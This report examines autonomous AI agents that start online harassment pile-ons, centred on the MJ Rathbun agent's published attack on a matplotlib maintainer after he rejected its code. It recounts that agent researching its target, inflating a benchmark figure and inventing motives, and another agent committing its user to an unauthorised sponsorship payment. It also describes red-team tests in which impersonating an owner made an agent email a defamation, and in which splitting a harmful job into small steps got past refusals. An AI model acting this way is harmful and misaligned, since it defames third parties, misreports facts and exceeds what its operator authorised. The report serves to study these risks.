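# Autonomous AI agents as instigators of online harassment pile-ons

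## What a pile-on is and how an agent can start one

In an online pile-on, many people send hostile messages to one target within a short time. It typically begins with an accusation, a public claim that a named person broke a norm the audience cares about. Nearly everything researchers know about pile-ons concerns accusations made by humans. Since early 2026, though, many thousands of people have been running AI agents, programs that use a language model to act on the internet for hours at a time without anyone approving each step. Some of these agents can publish, which means they can make accusations too.

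In a hypothetical case, someone sets up an agent to write about local government and leaves it running overnight. The agent misreads a set of council minutes and publishes a post falsely claiming that a named housing clerk buried complaints from tenants. Before breakfast, an account with 200,000 followers shares the link, adding the word "unbelievable". By evening, the clerk has several hundred messages from strangers. Most are insults, some include her home address, and a few threaten her. The agent started the pile-on with one post and sent none of the messages.

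### Pile-ons and other kinds of harassment

In *Pile-on harassment*, the British children's charity Barnardo's describes a pile-on as people joining together to harass, annoy or threaten a person or an online community, in groups that can be small or number in the thousands. The target may face insults, threats, false rumours, hacked accounts and doxxing (the publication of someone's personal details). The abuse can go on for a long time. Barnardo's says one person often starts it and "may not intend for others to join in".

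Researchers call this pattern networked harassment, because social media connect the attackers to one another, and distinguish it from two other kinds. In dyadic harassment, one person harasses another, as a stalker does. Normalised harassment is the routine name-calling in settings such as online gaming, where insults are common whoever is playing. In some murkier disputes, one side calls the other's conduct harassment because the label is useful. Dozens of vile emails from a single sender are still dyadic harassment, because networked harassment depends on how many people take part rather than how many messages they send.

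A pile-on harms its target through the volume of messages. *SoK*, a review of more than 150 research papers and news articles by Thomas, Akhawe and colleagues, sorts online attacks by what an attacker needs to succeed. It classes bullying, threats and incitement as toxic content, which requires only words or images and somewhere to put them. It puts dogpiling (another name for piling on) in a separate class, overloading, along with brigading, in which members of one online community go together to another place or profile to attack or disrupt it. Overloading requires amplification, and it forces the target to sort through hundreds of notifications or comments until taking part online becomes exhausting or impossible. A message that would be merely rude on its own can therefore do real harm when it is one of hundreds that day, and its author may not know about the others.

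### Agents, operators and model developers

A language model by itself takes in text and returns text. An agent is a language model running in a loop with tools, able to take actions such as publishing a web page without approval of each step. A controlling program sends the model a goal, some background and a list of available tools, which might include a web browser, a command line and an email account. The model returns text that names an action, such as a command to run. The program runs the command, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model, which returns the next action. This repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished. Unless somebody has built in a check, the program runs a command that publishes a web page the same way it runs one that looks up a date.

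With memory and a schedule, this loop can run for weeks. The model keeps nothing from one session to the next, so the software saves notes in files and loads them at the start of each session. A timer can start the loop, for example to check for new messages and answer them, so the agent can respond to criticism while the person who set it up is asleep.

A case unrelated to harassment shows what this looks like in practice. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on legal liability for agents, recounts how a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent contacted people connected with the event, negotiated with a Swiss businessman, and committed the man to a large sponsorship payment he had not authorised. An agent with a blog and a grievance to report can overstep in the same way and damage a third person's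 reputation.

Much of the present concern dates from the arrival of OpenClaw, free, open-source software for running agents on one's own computer. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released the first version, under a different name, in November 2025. A non-profit foundation now maintains the project and released version 2.0 in August 2026. OpenClaw connects to an outside language model, such as Anthropic's Claude, DeepSeek or one of OpenAI's GPT models, and users give it instructions through an ordinary messaging app. The Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a guide from a university research group, explains that a few text files supply the agent's identity, memory and capabilities. SOUL.md, the soul document, is the most relevant here because it describes in plain language who the agent is and how it should behave. The agent loads this file at the start of every session and may also edit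 it.

The operator is the person or organisation that sets up an agent, gives it accounts and instructions, and can switch it off. The model developer is the company or group that trained the language model on which the agent runs. One company often fills both roles for a commercial chatbot, but with OpenClaw different parties usually fill them, which matters when something goes wrong. The best documented example is MJ Rathbun, an OpenClaw agent that published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the plotting library matplotlib, after he turned down its code. Shambaugh (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, stressed that no central actor can shut such agents down, because they run on a mixture of commercial and open models and on free software already installed on hundreds of thousands of personal computers. The operator, who later came forward anonymously,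 told Shambaugh that the agent had switched between models from several providers, so no single developer could see all of its activity. Only the operator could both see what the agent was doing and stop it, but an operator can leave an agent unmonitored.

Moltbook, which also recurs in accounts of agents behaving badly, is a discussion site for AI agents. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched it on 28 January 2026, and Meta bought it in March. Under its rules, only agents may post, comment and vote, while humans may only read. Most of the agents there run on OpenClaw, and according to Schlicht they check the site about every half hour. In June 2026 the site reported roughly 207,000 human-verified agents out of 2.9 million registered. Shambaugh cites an early estimate from Tsinghua University that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity, so a screenshot of an agent denouncing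 someone on Moltbook is weak evidence of what agents do unprompted.

### Three roles in a pile-on

An agent can send the abuse itself. The Cyberbullying Research Center expected some time ago that autonomous conversational agents would become a main vehicle for harassment, because automation removes the time, creativity and effort that each attack used to require. Current models can write abusive messages. *HarmProfile* (2026), a study of harmful output from leading language models, includes one model's reply to a user who wanted a hateful message to a gay classmate. The reply contains slurs, a threat to expose him and a warning that others would beat him. Because the user explicitly asked for that text, the example doesn't show what an agent would do unasked.

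An agent can also pose as part of a crowd. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Thinking Through Generative AI Harms Among Users on Online Platforms* (2023), Sameer Hinduja warned that AI-made accounts could spread human-written hate speech further by liking, sharing and commenting on it. In an unverified account, a reader who commented on Shambaugh's blog described deleting a social media page after a stalker programmed 300 bots with the reader's personal information and set them to send insults. The target's inbox would look like a pile-on, but this is dyadic harassment because one stalker controlled all the bots.

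An agent can instead publish something that moves real people to act, which makes it the instigator. An instigator is whoever publishes the accusation that starts a pile-on, whether or not they send abuse or ask for it. The term is deliberately neutral about motive, because it is far from obvious what an agent's motive would be. The popular account in the invented case is an amplifier, a widely followed account or community that carries an accusation to a large audience.

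Instigation is by far the hardest of these roles to judge. A message full of slurs is itself evidence of abuse, and fake accounts leave evidence because they are not the people they appear to be. An accusation may offer neither kind of evidence. It doesn't have to contain a threat or a request to contact the target, and the people who send hostile messages afterwards each choose to do so. The passages Shambaugh quotes from MJ Rathbun's post, for example, accuse him by name of prejudice and insecurity but don't suggest that readers write to him.

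Existing schemes for classifying abuse do not work well for pile-ons and the posts that start them. The taxonomy by Thomas and colleagues classes incitement as toxic content and dogpiling as overloading, so it separates a post that calls for an attack from the attack itself. They argue that each class needs its own response. An accusation that does not call for an attack is even harder to classify, because their model assumes an attacker who intends to harm the target emotionally or control them by coercion. If Barnardo's is right, many human instigators have no such intent. It is unclear what evidence would show whether an agent had it.

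When a person's post sets off a pile-on, the lack of an explicit request to harass is weak evidence that the person didn't intend it, because a skilfully deniable post can read the same as an innocent one. New America's *Indirect Swarming and Its Threat to Democracies* describes Gamergate, a harassment campaign in which women connected with the video game industry received tens of thousands of messages threatening rape and death. Amplifiers wrote in coded language that only their own community understood, then denied any intention to harass because it had all been "just for fun". The analysis also argues that many legal systems still focus on the perpetrator and cope badly when no single perpetrator stands out.

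An accusation that draws a crowd is not necessarily misconduct. A tenant who names a negligent landlord, or an employee who reports a fraud, may set off a pile-on with a statement that is true and that people needed to hear. Whether the accusation was misconduct depends on other things, such as whether it was true, what checking came before it, and how likely its audience was to turn on the person named. Work on stochastic harassment addresses the last of these. The term describes harassment that a public statement makes likely across an audience, although no one can say which reader will commit it. When the accuser is an agent, the accusation may also be published without anyone having read it, which seldom happens in human cases. *Acting with AI* classes MJ Rathbun as a "Reputational Attack Agent" for this reason. By its account, the operator had authorised an open-ended goal and a means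 of publishing, and the agent then produced and published a personal attack that no human had reviewed.

### How much of this has happened

The public record contains one thoroughly documented attack written by an agent, and even that record has gaps. The operator is anonymous, and the only available activity logs cover what the agent did on the code-sharing site GitHub. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote and posted the piece without the operator directing or approving it, 20% that the operator directed it, and 5% that a human was pretending to be an AI. The case is also not a clear example of a pile-on. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw across the internet took the agent's side, mostly where someone had linked its post directly. These comments are good evidence that an agent's accusation can persuade strangers, but they were posted in discussion threads rather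 than sent to the target, so they don't show that the strangers became harassers.

Other cases fit more loosely. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers impersonated an agent's owner, told the agent about a fabricated emergency involving defamatory claims about a named person, and instructed it to spread the word. The agent emailed its full mailing list and other recipients. It also tried to post on Moltbook but couldn't, because its account had been suspended for an unrelated reason. Humans supplied both the accusation and the order to publish, and the recorded reactions include researchers complaining about spam. The examples in *HarmProfile* fit even more loosely. In one, a model wrote, on request, a false report that a well-known businessman had poisoned a water supply. This shows that material for a pile-on is easy to get, but the example involves no agent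 and no audience.

In November 2026, nine months after the attack on Shambaugh, Matias (2026), a researcher who studies online communities, was still asking on social media for examples of agents used for harassment and whether anyone was collecting them. The request linked only to Shambaugh's post. It can't establish how many cases exist, but someone in that field would probably have known of a list if one existed. Matias expects both deliberate and unintended cases to become more common.

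Researchers have studied human harassment much more, though less of that work concerns pile-ons than one might expect. Thomas and colleagues surveyed 50,000 people in 22 countries from 2016 to 2018. On average, 48% reported some form of online abuse and 5% reported sustained harassment or bullying, but the survey did not ask about pile-ons and predates agents of this kind. Much of what follows about crowds therefore comes from studies of people accused by other people. Those findings should carry over reasonably well, because the readers who join in are human even when an agent wrote the post. The findings might not carry over if readers treat an accusation differently when they know a machine wrote it, though in many cases they will not know.

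## How one agent came to publish an attack on a software maintainer

MJ Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh is the only known case in which outsiders can trace most of an agent's path from its instructions to a published accusation. The agent's GitHub activity and blog were public, and Shambaugh wrote four long posts about what happened. About six days after the attack, the agent's operator published an anonymous statement. Nearly everything known about the agent's set-up comes from that statement, which nobody has been able to verify.

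### The set-up

The operator described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether an AI could contribute to open-source scientific software. According to the passages Shambaugh quotes, its assignment was to find and fix bugs in science-related projects and submit the fixes. The agent ran on OpenClaw inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the operator's own data, and had several accounts of its own. The operator kept switching models, so it is unclear which one wrote the attack, and the AI Incident Database's *MJ Rathbun* page lists the model as unidentified.

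The agent scheduled most of its own work. On the operator's instructions, it set timed reminders to check GitHub for mentions of its account, look for new projects, copy and change their code, submit the changes and answer comments. It also built a website, because the operator wanted it to blog frequently about its work, reflect on improvements and document its dealings on GitHub. The operator could then read the blog instead of receiving messages, so the agent's progress reports were in effect public. If its work led to a quarrel with someone, the next report was likely to be about that person.

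These precautions protected only the operator. In the statement, the operator conceded that unwanted contributions might waste maintainers' time, but reasoned that "at worst, maintainers can close the PR and block the account". (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) Readers criticized the statement on the programmers' forum Hacker News, where one saw a double standard in isolating one's own data while letting the agent loose on strangers. This reasoning also held only if closing a pull request ended the matter, but the agent had a blog and a standing instruction to write about its work.

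### The rejected code

Matplotlib is a Python charting library that people download about 130 million times a month. Its volunteer maintainers had been struggling with a surge of poor contributions written by AI. They responded with a rule, described in Shambaugh's first post, that any new code needs a human in the loop who can show that they understand the change.

The change was tiny. In a few places, matplotlib joined arrays of numbers with a function that interleaves their values in memory. If the arrays have matching dimensions, copying each one as a block and then treating the result's rows as columns gives the same output faster. Shambaugh had found, measured and written up this improvement, which took him longer than making the change would have. He deliberately left it for a beginner, who could learn how the project operates by doing it. The programmer Willison (2026) noted in *12th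 February 2026* that the issue was labelled "Good first issue", which open-source projects use for such tasks.

On 10 February 2026 the agent submitted the change as pull request 31132. Shambaugh closed it, saying the issue was meant for human contributors. The maintainers decided only after the closure that the speed-up was too fragile and too dependent on the particular machine to be worth having, so they wouldn't have merged the code from a human either.

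### From rejection to publication

The agent then researched Shambaugh, who had turned it down. *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), a second post the agent published on its blog the same day, reproduces the commands it used. Under the comment "Research the target", one command fetched Shambaugh's GitHub profile and another searched for every issue and pull request he had opened in matplotlib. The agent found at least seven of his performance improvements that the project had accepted. According to Shambaugh, it also searched the wider internet for personal information about him.

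From these results the agent wrote a post of about 1,100 words titled *Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story*. Its website was a set of files on GitHub, so it published the post with the same commands it would use to submit code. It then commented on the closed pull request, tagging Shambaugh and linking to the post. The link was wrong, so it deleted the comment and posted a corrected one. By the agent's account, everything from submitting the code to finishing the attack took about two hours.

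Every step used tools the agent needed for its ordinary job. A coding agent needs to read a contributor's history, publish files and comment on pull requests, so its permissions would not have looked unusual.

### The text of the post

The agent began its post by saying, correctly at the time, that Shambaugh had closed its request because of who submitted it and that nobody had found fault with the code. Many open-source programmers believe that a project should judge code on its merits, so the agent was accusing Shambaugh of breaking a norm that its likely readers held.

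The agent also accused Shambaugh of hypocrisy, arguing that he did exactly the same kind of work himself. Its second post summed up the comparison as "his 25% speedup merged, my 36% speedup closed". But a stored copy of the agent's request, in Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132*, attributes the 36% figure to the benchmarks in the original issue, which Shambaugh had run. Those benchmarks showed a 36% gain in one situation and a 24% gain in another. The agent used the larger figure and presented it as the result of its own work. With the smaller figure, its speedup would have been slightly smaller than his.

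The hypocrisy charge also depended on leaving out context. Matplotlib's rule about human involvement would explain the closure, and so would the decision to reserve this issue for beginners. Neither reason concerns the quality of Shambaugh's own contributions. An experienced human contributor who took the task would also have defeated the purpose of reserving it.

The agent supplied motives in place of those reasons. It wrote that the contribution had threatened Shambaugh, and it attributed a thought to him in quotation marks: "If an AI can do this, what's my value?" It claimed that he had "lashed out" to protect "his little fiefdom" and diagnosed "insecurity, plain and simple". The agent had no evidence for any of this beyond a closed pull request and a list of his past work. Shambaugh complains more generally that the post presented hallucinated details, meaning falsehoods that a model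 generates as though they were facts. The thought attributed to him is the clearest invention in the passages he quotes. The agent introduced it as a guess, with "Here's what I think actually happened", but made the later claims without that hedge.

The post presents a dispute about project rules as a moral wrong. Its first heading is "When Performance Meets Prejudice", and it describes the closure as discrimination. Decent people feel they should oppose discrimination, whereas a maintainer applying a contribution policy too strictly is only a minor nuisance. The agent used the personal information it had found more gently, to argue that Shambaugh was "better than this".

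The post ends with an appeal to its readers. The agent asked whether "we" would "let gatekeepers like Scott Shambaugh decide who gets to contribute" or judge code on its merits, and said it knew where it stood. In the passages Shambaugh quotes, the agent doesn't ask anyone to contact him or take any other specific action, but it gives his full name and GitHub handle, so readers could have contacted him without searching. The only contact the agent itself made was the comment on the pull request.

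### The second post

In *Two Hours of War*, the agent wrote up the attack the way it might write up a bug fix, with headings for what it did, what it learned, the obstacles and the next steps. It described the speed-up first and the attack third, under the heading "Counterattack". There it recorded that it had written a "scathing blog post", linked to "the takedown" from the closed request and made it "a permanent public record".

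Rathbun lists four lessons: gatekeeping is real, research is "weaponizable", public records matter, and one should fight back against discrimination. The obstacles it lists are a command that needed its full file path, the broken link, and confusion over which folder the post belonged in. Rathbun does not suggest anywhere on the page that publishing a personal attack might have been a mistake. The agent planned next to watch whether "Scott responds or doubles down", consider appealing to the other maintainers, and document future incidents "to build a case for AI contributor rights".

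Although this page uses the words "target" and "counterattack", it is better evidence of what the agent did than of why. The commands are specific and fit the public record. A language model generated the explanations afterwards, for a blog meant to draw lessons from each day's work, and a model's later description of its reasons may not match whatever produced the earlier output. Still, the plan to watch for Shambaugh's response fits his own reading that the attack was meant to shame him into accepting the code.

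### The soul document

The Bau Lab explains that an OpenClaw agent does not choose whether to consult its soul document, so the model had the contents of MJ Rathbun's file in its context when it encountered Shambaugh's refusal. The operator published what they called the "current state" of that file, which had changed over time, so the published version may differ from the one the agent had loaded on 11 February.

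In the published file, the operator begins by telling the agent that it is not a chatbot, that it is important, and "Your a scientific programming God!" [sic]. OpenClaw's default file, the *SOUL.md template*, opens more modestly with "You're becoming someone." Although the grander description does not instruct the agent to attack anyone, it might make a rejection harder to reconcile with the rest of the prompt, since an agent described as a programming god would need to explain a volunteer's refusal of its code by something other than its own mistakes.

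Much of what follows in MJ Rathbun's soul document is stock material. OpenClaw's documentation includes a prompt that users who find their agent dull can paste in to make it rewrite its own soul document. Its instructions include having strong opinions and not hedging with "it depends", and both appear in MJ Rathbun's file in nearly the same words. A Japanese edition of the page gives more of the prompt, including rules on brevity, humour and swearing that also match the file closely, down to the examples of swearing. It is unclear whether the prompt was already in the documentation in February 2026, but the overlap is too close to be a coincidence, and the operator or the agent most likely used some version of it.

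"Call things out" comes from this stock material, where it has a narrow meaning. In OpenClaw's prompt, the user asks the agent to speak up when the user is about to do something foolish, and to do so with charm rather than cruelty. This is sensible advice for an assistant talking privately to its owner. But MJ Rathbun mostly dealt with strangers in public, where the same words could easily cover denouncing one of them. The rewriting also seems to have turned the user's request into the agent's own promise, since the agent's file has "If you're about to do something dumb, I'll say so".

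The file's instruction "Don't stand down" has no counterpart in the prompt. It continues with "If you're right, you're right!" and instructions not to let "humans or AI bully or intimidate" the agent and to push back when necessary. This passage comes closest in the file to describing what the agent did. It includes no way to check whether the agent is right, and it makes it easy for the agent to treat opposition as bullying. It also doesn't specify what pushing back may involve, so a polite reply asking Shambaugh to reconsider would have satisfied it just as well as an attack on his character.

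"Champion Free Speech", which also has no counterpart in the prompt, is an instruction to support the American First Amendment. That is a common political view, but combined with an order to blog often, it may have made the agent more likely to publish whenever it had a grievance.

The file's only limits on all this are the rule "Don't be an asshole" and a ban on leaking private material. Everything else is "fair game". Following the rule requires recognising one's own bad behaviour, which someone who believes they are exposing discrimination will rarely do. As a Hacker News reader observed, "nobody is ever the asshole to themselves in the heat of rationalization". The ban on leaking private material did not apply, because the agent had taken what it used about Shambaugh from public sources.

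A later version of the standard template includes an instruction to "check before public or outbound actions nobody asked for", but MJ Rathbun's file contains nothing similar. This omission may matter as much as what the file contains, but it doesn't show that the operator deleted a safeguard. The neighbouring lines are worded differently in AZ Computer Guru's *SOUL.md* (2026), a copy that a user saved in March, so the template was changing in those months and the February edition may not have included the instruction. The instruction might not have helped much anyway, since the operator had asked for blog posts.

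Commentators disagree about how ordinary the file is. Shambaugh thought the most remarkable thing about it was how ordinary it was. Getting a model to misbehave usually takes a jailbreak, an elaborate prompt designed to defeat its safety training, and he found no sign of one. 12 Grams of Carbon's *Tech Things*, a blog post about the dangers of OpenClaw, called it "a very tame configuration" that caused harm anyway. Some readers on Hacker News were more critical. One called the file malicious because it encouraged the agent to act brazenly, and thought one more sentence about considering the person on the receiving end would probably have prevented the attack.

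Both sides have a point. The file is combative, and anyone who had worked with a colleague like the one it describes would have expected arguments. But most of it is stock wording from the software's makers, with a few boastful additions, and many other operators have probably written something similar.

### The operator's messages

According to the statement, the operator rarely supervised the agent and sent it replies of five to ten words. Typical messages were "what code did you fix?", "any blog updates?" and "respond how you want". When the agent reported that someone had commented on its work or mentioned it, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me".

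That last message deserves more attention than the soul document's bluster because it means the agent had been reporting its encounters with other people to its operator, who told it to stop reporting them. The reports had served as a check on the agent, though nobody had designed them as one, and the operator ended them to save effort. It is unknown whether the agent reported the closure of its pull request before writing about it.

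The operator claimed not to know why the agent had responded with "some kind of takedown blog post". The operator then denied having instructed the agent to attack Shambaugh's GitHub profile, wrote "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", and denied having reviewed the post before it went up. The middle statement seems to be missing a "not", since it sits between two denials and the phrase "what to say or how to respond" is more natural after a negative. Taken literally, it is an admission that the operator directed the agent's replies.

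Shambaugh and 12 Grams of Carbon both quote the sentence in the same form, so the slip is probably the operator's own. The statement has a similar muddle elsewhere. 12 Grams of Carbon quotes a passage in which the operator wrote of not connecting the agent to Moltbook in the beginning, but readers on Hacker News quoted another that says, "Early on I connected MJ Rathbun to Moltbook". The operator may well have lost track of a negative in both places. But the sentence with the slip concerns the point in dispute, and the operator's intended meaning remains an inference. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reported the denials but omitted that sentence.

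After publication, the agent told the operator that its comment on the matplotlib request was drawing negative feedback. By the same account, the operator replied only "you should act more professional". The agent kept running for six days after the attack, and the operator has not explained why.

### Whether anyone told the agent to do it

Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that an agent acted alone, 20% that an operator ordered or approved the attack, and 5% that a human was posing as an AI. These are the judgements of one well-informed person, who was also the target. They are still the most careful estimates available, though the evidence behind them varies a good deal in strength.

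Software was almost certainly running the account. The best-known evidence is a record of the account's activity on GitHub, which Shambaugh collected using a method that a reader named Robert Lehmann had shown him. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, which one person could hardly have kept up by hand. The attack appeared 8 hours into this period, which also included the code submission and a later apology.

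That is strong evidence against a human pretending to be an AI throughout, but much weaker evidence against an operator who sent one instruction in the eighth hour and then left the agent to carry on. A sceptic on Hacker News objected that activity before and after a post does not rule out a human having written it. The objection is sound, and the statement itself makes clear that the operator could message the agent at any time.

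The writing supports a similar conclusion. Shambaugh points to the bold type, headings and short leading questions in the agent's posts, all common in text from language models. The operator's statement has spelling mistakes, wanders more, and has the curly apostrophes that word processors insert, while the agent's posts have straight ones. The agent also produced its research and two posts of around 1,000 words faster than a person could have. This is good evidence that a model wrote the attack, but it doesn't show whether the operator ordered it, because a model following orders would have written in the same style and at the same speed.

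The evidence on whether the agent acted alone or under orders is less conclusive. The operator denied ordering the attack, but had a strong motive to deny it. In a GitHub comment, the agent wrote that the advice to avoid arguing with maintainers came only after the matplotlib incident. It also claimed to have deployed itself, and Shambaugh sensibly gives the comment little weight. He finds it telling that the agent apologised and attacked nobody else, since someone trying to cause trouble would probably have continued. The attack stayed online after the apology, which suggests that nobody was cleaning up after the agent. A blog post about a minor code change also seemed unlikely to attract much attention.

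Other facts fit an operator who was more involved. The operator is anonymous, waited six days to speak and offered only a conditional apology. The whole statement, including the soul document, could be invented. Interest in OpenClaw was intense at the time, so a story about an agent attacking a human was a good way to get attention. Within an hour or two of the story spreading on Hacker News, someone created a cryptocurrency named after the agent, which gave at least one person a chance to profit. Shambaugh suspects this was the work of opportunists with no link to the operator. A commenter on his blog thought the attack differed too much in tone from the agent's other posts to be its own work, and suspected that a person was playing a role through the agent.

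Shambaugh's reasons for thinking a human might have been posing as an AI are mainly that the event was novel and that many humans were posing as bots on Moltbook. Neither is direct evidence about this account, and the activity record makes the idea hard to defend, so a probability of 5% seems about right, or even too high.

How one divides the rest depends largely on how surprising it would be for an agent to do this unasked. One sceptic on Hacker News thought it much more likely that a person had got angry than that a wholly new phenomenon had appeared exactly once. Another reader's experience makes unprompted action seem less surprising. Six months earlier, that reader had left Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code running in a loop on simple projects. When asked to write software libraries, it tried to publish them to public registries, and when asked to write a book, it drifted into writing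 marketing copy and prepared emails to editors. The tool didn't attack anyone, but it repeatedly went beyond its task and tried to involve the outside world without being asked.

The form of the attack is also fairly easy to explain. As another reader pointed out, programmers whose code has been refused have long written furious posts calling maintainers hypocrites and dictators. Language models learn from text written by people, which presumably includes many of these posts. A prompt that contains a rejection, a blog and an order not to stand down resembles the opening of such a post, and a model may simply continue in the same style.

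The same reader disputed that the agent's values were at fault. Most people approve of calling out discrimination, the reader argued, and the agent's error was to see discrimination where there was none, so the remedy is an agent that gets fewer things wrong. This explains the indignation, but not why the agent searched for personal information about Shambaugh and invented his private thoughts. A person who sincerely believed that Shambaugh had been unfair could have said so without doing either.

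Shambaugh splits the 75% probability he gives to the agent having acted alone between two explanations for its combative soul document: the operator wrote the file more or less as published, or the agent gradually rewrote it. He thinks the truth probably lies between them. The spelling mistakes suggest that a person wrote at least some of the file. It also contains an instruction to tell the user about any changes, so an operator who knew nothing of them must have missed the notices or never received any. But OpenClaw's default file includes an invitation for the agent to revise it, and many lines in the published version read as if a model wrote them. The operator could not say when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" had appeared, and assumed that some of the drift came from the agent's time on Moltbook.

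OpenClaw's personality prompt complicates this division, because lines that sound machine-written could have entered the file in one step, when a person pasted in the prompt and the agent carried it out. The agent would technically have edited itself, but by the operator's choice and without any drift. The free-speech line also fits the drift story badly, because it contains the misspelling "ammendment", which people make far more often than language models do. The agent might have copied the line from a human's post, but the simpler explanation is that the operator typed it and forgot, or preferred not to remember. In a farewell post that Shambaugh quotes, the agent said of the file, "I wrote this. Or maybe it was written for me," which doesn't settle who wrote it.

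Shambaugh argues that whether an operator ordered the attack matters less than people think, because a tool that attacks on command and one that attacks unprompted are both dangerous. The warning is fair, but the answer affects how many such attacks to expect. More are likely if an ordinary file and an unattended blog are enough than if an operator has to give the order, because careless operators surely outnumber malicious ones.

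The records that could show why the agent published the attack were on the operator's machine. The messages sent to the agent in the eight hours before publication would show whether anyone had asked for the attack. Dated versions of the soul document would show who added each line and which lines were in force that night. The full prompt would identify the model and show what text it had been given when it began to write. Researchers could also rerun that prompt many times, with and without the line "Don't stand down", and count how often an attack resulted. The public GitHub record contains none of this. In a closing notice that readers quoted on Hacker News, the operator announced that the agent would stop on 17 February and that its virtual machine would be deleted, leaving its internal structure "unrecoverable".

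## Other ways an agent comes to accuse someone in public, and what can stop the post

If MJ Rathbun's operator did order the attack on Shambaugh, the agent was a tool for someone with a grudge. No real case of that kind has been confirmed, so the evidence on whether agents would obey such an order comes from laboratory tests. *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* (2025) records tests on teams of agents, in which one agent plans a job and hands the work to others. One job was to open an online forum for people who hate a named film star, with a description attacking him as an actor and a husband. In a team running on software called Magentic, the planning agent broke the job into such small instructions that the agent controlling the web browser had nothing obvious to refuse. With different software, LangGraph, the browsing agent received the whole job, recognised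 it as harmful and refused.

Another job was to find and run a program to send hateful messages to a particular account on X. The Magentic planner identified this as harmful but passed it on anyway, because it had no clear instructions for what to do when planning failed. These are single records, so they don't show how often agents comply with such requests, but they suggest that a refusal can depend on how the software divides up the work. MJ Rathbun's attack also consisted of steps that looked harmless one at a time.

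### Deceiving the agent

A stranger can also get someone else's agent to make an accusation. *Agents of Chaos* tested this with six OpenClaw agents, each running on an isolated virtual machine with access to email, the chat service Discord and a command line. Four used Kimi K2.5, a model that anyone can download, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to break the agents by impersonating people, pressuring the agents and planting instructions. The study gives no failure rates because its aim was to find out what could go wrong, and one example is enough to show that.

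The defamation test came after those two weeks. A researcher posing as the owner of an agent called Ash falsely told it that a man named Haman Harasha was trying to harm the owner and all Jews. Ash emailed the accusation to its whole mailing list, and within minutes several recipients were asking the researcher about it. The name is Hebrew for "Haman the wicked", the villain of the Book of Esther, who plots to kill the Jews of Persia. That story was almost certainly in the model's training data, but this didn't prevent Ash from spreading the accusation.

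This was one attempt on one agent, and the victim was fictional. Several researchers had failed to impersonate an owner before one of them found a method that worked. But an attacker can keep trying, and the weakness is hard to remove. OpenClaw's prompt identifies the owner but gives the model no way to verify that a message comes from that person. The model also receives its instructions and everything it reads as one stream of text, so a false claim of authority can look much like a real one.

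The content of the lie may have mattered too. In an earlier test, Ash had disabled its own email set-up to protect a stranger's secret. In discussing that case, the researchers cite work showing that people find it easier to harm others when they believe they are serving a moral cause. It is uncertain whether this applies to language models, but the forged emergency gave Ash such a cause, and MJ Rathbun presented its attack as resistance to discrimination.

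Agents in the same study also resisted manipulation. One refused to post a fake emergency bulletin on Moltbook after decoding the hidden instructions inside it. In another case, an agent called Doug warned a second agent, Mira, that a named researcher was trying the same trick on both of them, though their owner had only reminded them to check their email. Doug was right, and Mira agreed to stop complying with the researcher's requests. The study's researchers welcomed this but worried that agents passing on warnings about people could just as easily pass on false ones, which prompted the Haman Harasha test.

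### Learning from other agents

MJ Rathbun's operator suspected that some of the agent's combative lines came from its time on Moltbook. The largest body of evidence on whether agents influence each other comes from Chirper.ai, an X-like social network where every user is an AI agent. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) analysed 7 million English posts that 32,000 agents wrote there between April 2023 and May 2024. Most of the agents started with a "backstory", a short prompt that set their personality much as a soul document does. The agents remembered their past activity and repeatedly chose their next action from a menu that included posting, replying and following.

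About 31% of the agents posted something toxic at least once, according to Google's Perspective tool, which scores text for abusiveness. As on human networks, most of the toxic posts came from many moderately toxic accounts rather than a few extreme ones. But toxic agents clustered together less in their follow network than toxic people do. Hashemi and Macy measured this clustering on a scale from 0 (no clustering) to 1 (complete separation from everyone else). The agents scored 0.064, while two human networks scored 0.125 and 0.150. Excluding agents with only one to three toxic posts raised the agents' score to 0.10, still below both human scores. Well-behaved agents were therefore less separated from hostile ones than well-behaved people usually are.

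Of the agents that had posted toxic material, 80% got slightly more engagement on their harmless posts than on their toxic ones. The other 20% got far more on their toxic posts, and Hashemi and Macy suggest that these agents could act as "super-spreaders".

How the toxicity arose is harder to establish. The agents' posts drifted away from their backstories, and connected agents became about six times more alike over a year. Similarity also grew among the 4,805 agents that had no backstory. This is consistent with agents picking up habits from one another, but the finding concerns the content of posts in general rather than hostility, and the study is, by its own account, descriptive rather than causal.

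Another of their results suggests that other agents have limited influence. They trained a program to predict whether an agent would be friendly or hostile towards humans. It scored about 80 out of 100 on a standard measure of accuracy when given only the agent's backstory, and only 83 when also given the posts and opinions of the agent's neighbours. If OpenClaw agents are similar, MJ Rathbun's soul document probably mattered more than anything it read on Moltbook, though Chirper's agents ran on much older models.

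The Chirper agents' hostility was also mostly aimed at humans in general, under hashtags such as #KillAllHumans, which accuse nobody in particular. *Agents of Chaos* describes a closer example. After the incident with the secret, Ash posted an account of events on Moltbook. Another agent then put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing a researcher's password, although the researcher had asked Ash to delete it. The accusing agent seems to have misread a post, and its false public accusation was against another agent rather than a person.

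### Answering a question wrongly

A public reply bot can accuse someone without any hostility. When a user on a social network asks the bot what a named person did, the model may invent an answer that everyone in the thread can read. AI errors have already led crowds to target the wrong person. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes tests for the underlying weakness in the latest version of Apertus, a Swiss open model. The developers asked it about a lawsuit that never took place and prompted it for information about private individuals.

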